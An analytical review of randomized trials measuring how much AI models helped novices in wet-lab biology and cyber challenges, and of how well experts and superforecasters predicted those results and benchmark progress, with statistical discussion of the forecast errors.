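The trial was motivated by the worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. By early 2025, models were beating experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

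Participants worked alone on the same five tasks, using low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The preregistered main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

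Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants could substantially change a result like this. If two more participants with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks to get a steadier estimate. Their analysis assumes that AI has similar but not identical effects on different tasks, so tasks that many people completed help to estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. The pooled estimate is a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 for completing all three core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The models probably helped a little, but they may not have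 helped at all.

### Predictions for each arm

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results were known. The table shows the median forecasts of the share of people who would complete the core tasks, and the assumption that Active Site used to decide how many participants to recruit.

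| | Internet alone | Internet and models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 3% to 14% | 2% to 13% | −9 to +6 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

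Every group's median forecast was too high for both arms, so the forecasters overestimated the novices as well as the AI. The overall forecast of 12% for the control arm was within that arm's interval, but the 27% forecast for people with models was clearly too high, at about twice the upper end of the interval. The virologists' forecasts were far too high for both arms.

Active Site's researchers did worse than the typical forecaster, although they had designed the tasks and run pilots. They had assumed that 53% of the control arm would pass the cell-growing task, and 55% did. For the other two core tasks, they had assumed pass rates of 59% and 42%, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

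Forecasters who estimate the chance of success on each task reasonably well could still be far off on a main outcome that requires several successes, because their errors multiply. For example, if someone overestimates the chance of passing each of three independent tasks by 25%, their forecast for passing all three is almost double the true figure (1.25³ is about 1.95).

The researchers also relaxed the threshold for passing one core task after the study ended, but before they knew which participants had used models. They had found the original threshold unrealistic given the materials they supplied. Forecasters who had the stricter threshold in mind overestimated by more than the table suggests.

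Using the models seems to have made participants less optimistic about them. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. By contrast, the programmers in METR's first trial had barely changed their minds, perhaps because a failed experiment shows more clearly than a slow task that the advice was bad. Like the outside forecasters, the participants without models had to imagine how much the models would help.

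### Measuring the error as a ratio or a difference

The overall forecast of AI's effect is consistent with the trial's result as a ratio but not as a difference. It implies a ratio of 27/12, or 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. It also implies a difference of 15 percentage points, which is far outside the trial's interval for the difference.

The interval for the difference comes from the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

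SE = √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038

The measured difference is −1.4 points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of about −9 to +6. This formula is rough when so few people succeed. A method better suited to small counts gives −10 to +7. All the forecasts in the table fall outside that interval, though the superforecasters' 8 points does so only just.

The two measures give different results because the forecast of 15 points was wrong about the control arm as well as about AI. If the forecasters had known that 6.6% of the control arm would succeed, but had still expected models to multiply that rate by 2.25, they would have forecast 14.8% for the arm with models, a difference of 8.2 points. The forecast missed the measured difference by 16.4 points. About 6.8 of those came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, and the other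 9.6 from overestimating the ratio.

Even the error in the ratio may be partly due to chance. On a log scale, the forecast ratio is 1.05 above the result and the standard error is about 0.61, a miss of 1.7 standard errors. The forecasts for METR's first trial missed by about eight standard errors. Active Site's trial is therefore much weaker evidence that experts misjudge how much AI multiplies people's success, but it is good evidence that they misjudged how many people would succeed.

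The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate on the success rates but the most accurate on the ratio. Their medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They deserve little credit for this. Their ratio is close to 1 partly because they expected so many people to succeed without AI, which left less room for improvement. A forecast of no effect, a ratio of 1, would also have been closer to the measured ratio of 0.79 than their forecast was.

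Dividing one median by another also gives only a rough estimate of the ratio people expected. For example, three forecasters might expect success rates to rise from 5% to 27%, from 12% to 14% and from 30% to 35%. Their median forecasts would be 12% and 27%, the same as in the real survey, which gives a ratio of 2.25. But two of them expect a ratio of about 1.2, and the third expects 5.4. To score beliefs about the ratio properly, researchers would have to calculate it for each forecaster and take the median.

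The difference is usually more useful for assessing risk, because it shows how many more people could do the work. The superforecasters' medians imply that if 1,000 novices tried these tasks, models would add 80 successes, and the virologists' medians imply 100. The virologists' medians also imply that 300 would succeed without AI. An official who believed that forecast would have good reason to worry about novices with a search engine, because restrictions on AI models would not affect those 300.

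The ratio may be a better guide for a harder task, where fewer people would succeed without help. If only 2% would succeed without help, the success rate can't fall by 10 percentage points, but a ratio can still apply. However, nobody has shown that the ratio stays constant as tasks get harder, and the measured ratio varied across these five tasks.

Shrinkage would have improved the forecast of the ratio but would not have corrected the forecast of the difference. Halving the logarithm of 2.25 gives a ratio of 1.5, close to both pooled estimates. Applying that ratio to the forecast of 12% for the control arm gives 18% with models, a difference of 6 points, which is at the edge of the interval. The factor of one half is only an illustration, but an analyst using any factor would also have to correct the forecast for the control arm.

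### How much the groups differed

The superforecasters' median forecasts of the success rates were the most accurate, and the virologists' were the least accurate. With only 17 virologists, much of the gap could be due to who happened to take part. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, on both arms. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in the arm with models, where the virologists' median was 40% and everyone else's was 20% (*p* = 0.065). These tests compare averages rather than medians, so a few extreme forecasts can obscure a difference between typical members of two groups.

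Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew new groups at random from the actual respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the medians each time. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters had the lowest median forecast, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems too strong because it may change in almost a quarter of the draws.

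A ranking of individual forecasters gives firmer evidence about the virologists' accuracy. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and precision. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologists being in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. But the 12 questions are not independent, because someone who was too optimistic about novices would probably have done badly on many of them.

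### Forecasts of a repeat

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one. By then they knew the trial's result, which led them to slightly lower their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak. They also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with the same tasks and number of participants but newer models. The median forecast for people with models was 7% in 2026 (the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%) and 11% in 2030 (8% to 15%).

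The range for 2026, 6% to 7.5%, is too narrow for a single trial of this size to confirm. In an arm of 77 people, five successes would be 6.5% and six would be 7.8%, so five is the only result within the range. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, a repeat of the trial would produce five successes only about 18% of the time. The range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, and each of them may have been much less certain than it suggests.

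Their agreement on such a low number is surprising, since the typical forecaster had expected 27% a few months before. An estimate of 7% is reasonable for mid-2025 models, because only four people in that arm had succeeded. But a forecast of 7% for 2026 implies that better models would add only one or two successes among 77 people.

Newer evidence suggests that the forecasts for repeats may be too low. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on parts of the work that need only a computer. Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find greater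 uplift.

How much greater depends on why the novices failed. If they mostly lacked practical skill, improvements in written advice would help only slowly, and 11% in 2030 could be about right. If many failed because they followed bad advice, newer models could remove that obstacle all at once. The conversations show that bad advice was at least part of the problem, but not how many of the people who received it would have failed at the bench anyway.

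A repeat of the same size might not settle the question either. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial with a control rate of 6.6% would need about 240 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a ratio of 2.25, and about 1,800 per arm for a ratio of 1.4. Active Site had planned for 75 per arm because it expected a much larger difference.

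Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but no repeat appears to have reported a result. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, argues for running trials of this depth about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. The co-author considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than funding. The co-author also found the recorded predictions very useful as a reference point for interpreting the result.

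### Other trials of dangerous abilities

Novices gained far more from AI in a study that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people without biology training on computer-based biology problems, and those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That entire interval is just above the one for Active Site's main outcome, although accuracy on questions and completion of laboratory work are different measures. A forecaster who relied on AI's benefit in computer-based tasks to predict its benefit in the laboratory would have greatly overestimated the latter in 2025.

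RAND ran a cybersecurity trial of similar size for the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. AI's effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant. Novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish the easiest of three attacks than novices without it. For people with technical backgrounds, the difference was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks. No outside forecasts of this result appear to be on record.

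The trial shows how quickly a result can stop being a good guide to the next. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour with little human guidance, for less than $20 in total. Anyone who had predicted the result of a repeat trial by adding a few points to the first result would have been badly wrong if the new participants had been allowed to use such an agent.

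That jump came from a change in the kind of tool as well as from better models. The human participants had used chatbots and had to carry out the steps themselves, whereas the agent carried them out. People still have to do laboratory work by hand, so a similar jump is less likely in a repeat of Active Site's trial. But forecasters of any repeat need to know which tools participants will have, because "newer models" could mean a better chatbot or a system that carries out most of the steps.

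Experts have also estimated AI's effect on cyberattacks, but there was no trial to check their estimates against. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts took part in a modified Delphi study, a procedure in which experts typically give estimates, see each other's and then revise their own. The researchers needed thousands of estimates, so they also had a language model play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values. This check could catch estimates that looked odd to a specialist, but it might have missed forecasts like the virologists' 30% and 40%, which presumably looked plausible to virologists. If the researchers had also asked the nine experts to predict the completion rates in RAND's trial, at least some of their judgements about uplift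 could now be scored.

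## Forecasts of what AI systems can do by themselves

Benchmarks are easier to repeat than uplift trials, so researchers can check forecasts of AI capability against many more results. Most recorded forecasts of capability have been too low, while forecasts for the uplift trials of programmers and biology novices were too high.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. The table shows the probabilities the forecasters gave to four AI results that later occurred.

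| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Neither group thought any of these results more likely than not, although the experts were less surprised than the superforecasters.

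The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the domain experts' was 0.60 million.

Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which such rules predict well. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have done worse than the forecasters, because scores rose by even more than the forecasters expected.

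### A test for virologists

Biologists also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in their own field. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in virology experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

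This error matters because the participants' estimates of epidemic risk depended on whether AI would match the virologists. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists in a test in early 2026. Someone who holds both beliefs consistently must give that condition at most a 20% chance of being true, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. An official who relied on the 0.3% figure after April 2025 would have been using an estimate that the experts' own answers had made obsolete.

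### An expert panel's benchmark forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

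Three of the questions concern measures that have since changed a lot. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and the forecasts cover its first three tiers, which range from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) contains difficult programming problems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how many hours a human expert would take, that a model can complete 80% of the time.

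| Measure | When the panel answered | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% | At least 33% |
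| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was somewhat low. The median expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, and the best score was just under that. The forecasts for later years were much further off. The median expert gave only a 25% chance to a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a member of the panel, already reports a score of 94%. The median expert expected the score to rise from 19% in April 2025 to 75% by the end of 2030, which is more than five and a half years, but the rise took less than a year and a half. The public expected only 50% by 2030.

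The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast also failed quickly, but this result is less certain because the test is small. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% (5 of 15 problems) soon after the survey closed, which matched the median forecast for 2030. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The best score therefore rose fivefold, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's score runs from about 15% to 58%, so the forecast of 14% for 2026 is just outside it. Todd reports a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025.

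The time-horizon forecast looked only eight months ahead, to the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, which was 3 hours. On a log scale, the increase from 1.5 hours was almost 90% of the growth that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

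The experts' forecasts for the time horizon also imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 is a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the superforecasters predicted 2028. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, though the Mythos result came almost immediately.

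METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not test every model and that its results can appear some time after a model's release. A sudden jump in this measure can therefore reflect the timing of the tests as well as the pace of progress, so anyone forecasting the published figure also has to predict METR's testing schedule.

### Long-standing mathematical problems

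The largest recorded error concerns mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054.

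In September 2026, AI appeared to have solved one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects these papers to lead to further discoveries if mathematicians can absorb their ideas. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The median researcher had expected such a result to take about 29 years, but it took less than two.

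LEAP's experts came closer, but they also expected slower progress than occurred. In August and September 2025, they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* reports that AI became able to solve some of the hardest problems around mid-May 2026, roughly eight months after that survey.

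One event can't refute a 10% forecast, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many forecasters with low estimates cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. A forecaster who thought the question depended on an award could have expected rapid progress in mathematics and still given a low probability for 2027. But other forecasters doubted AI's ability, arguing that such problems need conceptual breakthroughs that current AI could not produce.

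Mathematicians seem to have been surprised as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that one of OpenAI's results had seemed "complete science fiction". Reactions like this are weaker evidence than forecasts, because the most surprised mathematicians may have been the most likely to write in.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

Forecasters predicted the 2025 results of several benchmarks well. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year. The table shows the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced around the time of the survey.

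| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was closer to the result than the starting score was on all five benchmarks, though only slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified. It was almost exactly right on two, too high on one and clearly too low on two.

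These forecasters were an unusual group. The AI Digest recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as well, so a belief in rapid progress does not explain the group's accuracy.

Their success on FrontierMath may be partly due to the starting score they saw. They expected a rise of 16 points in a year, from 24% to 40%. LEAP's experts answered about half a year later, with more information about AI progress in general, and expected a rise of 12 points in about eight and a half months, from 19% to 31%. Both groups therefore expected a rise of about 1.4 points a month, and most of the gap between their forecasts comes from the starting scores.

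Even forecasts made only a year ahead can be inaccurate. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 50% success that year. By early March, the forecast already looked clearly too low.

The best-known forecast that was too high is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary analysis of newer data.

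At 75% of the scenario's pace, developments it placed 12 months after its publication would take 16 months, and those it placed at the end of 2027 would arrive in late 2028. The scenario's error is much smaller than the errors of people who expected slow progress. On FrontierMath, progress was at least four times as fast as LEAP's median expert expected.

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. They preferred to average over categories, such as benchmarks and revenue. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Accuracy also varied widely between predictions. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, mainly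 because Lifland and Kokotajlo later lowered their estimate of what the speedup had been in early 2025.

Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the course of events its creators thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. When delays are more likely than accelerations, the most likely date comes before the median, so scoring the scenario as a median forecast makes its creators seem to have expected faster progress than they did.

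Some company leaders' forecasts were also too early. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. No such system existed by then. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That wording is too vague to score strictly, and the forecast period has a year left.

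Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more specific forecast that came very close. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were near a solution to a Millennium problem, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and that he expected it within a year or a year and a half. The apparent solution came from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind, two months after that period ended. LEAP's forecasters with high estimates often cited Hassabis, while those with low estimates mostly ignored or dismissed such statements. One forecaster with a low estimate cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

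Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. This is a rough judgement based on statements that Todd selected, not a score on a fixed list of predictions. Leaders also have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress, so their better record in this period doesn't show that they would recognise a slowdown.

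### How general the underestimates are

Counting only the forecasts scored so far exaggerates how often forecasters underestimate AI progress, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong early. Suppose a panel forecasts the 2030 scores on two benchmarks, one too low and the other too high by the same amount. The score on the first benchmark may pass its forecast in 2026, but nobody can be sure that the other forecast was too high until the end of 2030. The LEAP forecasts for 2030, the virology-test dates and the researchers' forecast of 2054 were all scored early because progress overtook them.

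Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed avoid this problem. Nine of the forecasts above predicted benchmark scores for such a date: three from the 2022 tournament, LEAP's forecast of FrontierMath for 2025, and five from the AI Digest. Six were too low, two were almost exactly right, and one was too high. Underestimates are still the most common error, but the pattern is less extreme than in the long-range forecasts. This is a small sample, and two of the nine forecasts concern the same FrontierMath result.

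Most of these questions also allow larger underestimates than overestimates, because they ask for the best score to date, which can't fall. LEAP's experts predicted 31% on FrontierMath when the best score was already 19%, so their forecast could have been at most 12 points too high but up to 69 points too low. The average error across such questions would tend to show underestimation even if forecasts were too high as often as too low.

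### How these forecasts differ from forecasts of a trial

When people forecast the result of a trial, the AI system it tests usually already exists. The experts who predicted the result of METR's first trial, for example, could have tried the same coding tools themselves. But people who forecast a benchmark score for 2030 are forecasting the performance of systems that nobody has built, so they have to predict research progress, spending on computing power, and whether companies will train their models for the kind of problem in the benchmark.

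Forecasters also have to predict whether anyone will publish a score. Some AI Digest forecasters forecast low Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid reporting strong hacking abilities. The RE-Bench result came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models of the time might have scored higher.

Errors about the pace of progress also grow with time. Suppose a forecaster thinks the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, but it actually doubles every four. After one year, the true figure is 2.4 times the forecast. After five years, it is about 86 times the forecast. Errors don't compound this way in forecasts of a trial, because an AI tool changes little or not at all over a few months of testing.

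A wrong belief about the pace of progress also affects every benchmark at once. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average error is as uncertain as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth only 2. The projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform test unrelated treatments, from cash transfers to text messages, so their errors are probably much less correlated than those of forecasts about AI benchmarks.

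If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. If a single burst of progress would produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the olympiad result alone. The correct figure is somewhere in between. The forecasters were still badly surprised, but perhaps by one development rather than four.

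AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. People who expected a return to the earlier pace would have forecast too low in mathematics, programming and virology, even if they understood each field well. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to expect the faster trend could forecast too high in all three.

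## Why forecasts of capability ran low and forecasts of uplift ran high

Most forecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, but in both uplift trials with outside forecasts, experts expected AI to help people more than it did. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra calls it conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate AI's usefulness in the real world.

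The two errors don't contradict each other, because the forecasts were about different things. As a rough model, treat uplift as the product of what an AI system can do (*C*) and the share of that ability that ends up helping the user (*K*). Then

forecast uplift / actual uplift = (forecast *C* / actual *C*) × (forecast *K* / actual *K*)

When a trial tests an existing system, forecasters can look up its benchmark scores, so most of their error probably comes from *K*. A forecast of a future benchmark score involves only *C*. A forecast of an uplift trial in 2030 would involve both, and the errors could cancel. For example, someone who expects half the true capability (*C*) and twice the true share (*K*) would predict the uplift exactly.

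### Benchmark scores as a guide to usefulness

People may overestimate uplift because they take benchmark scores too literally. When METR ran its first trial with programmers, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives this as part of the reason the slowdown in that trial surprised METR and other experts.

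In that benchmark, a model solves a problem if its code passes automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. A score of 50% on the benchmark would therefore be roughly 25% by the maintainers' standard.

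That gap can explain only part of the experts' error. They predicted that AI would cut completion times by 38% or 39%. Halving that saving would still have left a predicted cut of about 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer. The AI models in the review also had only one attempt at each problem, while developers in the trial could ask for corrections. METR says only that the gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

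In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, which allowed a more direct test of whether higher benchmark scores mean more finished work. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of code changes that projects accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher (interval from 1.4 lower to 4.3 higher). Five ordinary model upgrades didn't raise that share either.

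The acceptance rate is a poor measure of uplift, though. Projects were already accepting more than 90% of changes, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, the author accepted their own change in 95% of cases, and in 90% of cases nobody else had approved it. The number of accepted changes per week has no such limit, and it rose by 2.4% after upgrades. The interval runs from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise, so a modest benefit is possible. Neither measure shows how much time developers saved.

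Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. This would also fit METR's pilot on a fixed research task, in which people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with an older model. That task was hard enough for a better model to make a difference. If Hua is right, a benchmark of hard problems can be a good guide to uplift on hard problems but a poor one for a typical day's work.

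*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) lists 24 cases in which a system scored well on a benchmark but failed at what mattered in use. In one, beginning programmers followed an AI assistant's wrong suggestions and spent a long time on fruitless debugging. But a list of failures can't show how common they are. Taking benchmark scores at face value also doesn't explain why people underestimated future scores, or why forecasters of the laboratory trial overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

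### How much users get out of a model

Forecasters may also imagine a skilled user, while real participants draw out only part of what a model can do. The best evidence for this comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the trial of novices on computer-based biology problems. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without the models.

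The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The trial's higher figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%.

Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%, so the novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the models' answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. A few participants had found questions from that test online, which may have helped.

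People can use a model so poorly that they get only half of its ability and still show a large uplift. Uplift also depended on what the control group had. In a long virology task, both groups received the key scientific paper, and participants with models did no better than those without.

Some participants in the laboratory trial also underused the models. According to Hong and colleagues, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped a model advise them. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This is weak evidence about whether heavier use helps, because the interval is wide and people who are struggling may ask for more help.

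Poor use of chatbots could also lead experts to forecast low benchmark scores, because those who get little out of the models themselves may underestimate them. But the same experience should make them expect little uplift, and the experts in both trials predicted large uplift.

### Steps that AI does not help with

A benchmark usually tests one kind of task, whereas useful work often requires several steps, and AI may help with only some of them. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control arm succeeded at growing cells and 6.6% completed all three core tasks. About 12% of those who grew cells therefore completed the other two tasks as well. With models, 69% succeeded at growing cells. If the models had made no difference to the other two tasks, overall success would have been

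without models: 0.55 × 0.12 ≈ 6.6%

with models: 0.69 × 0.12 ≈ 8.3%

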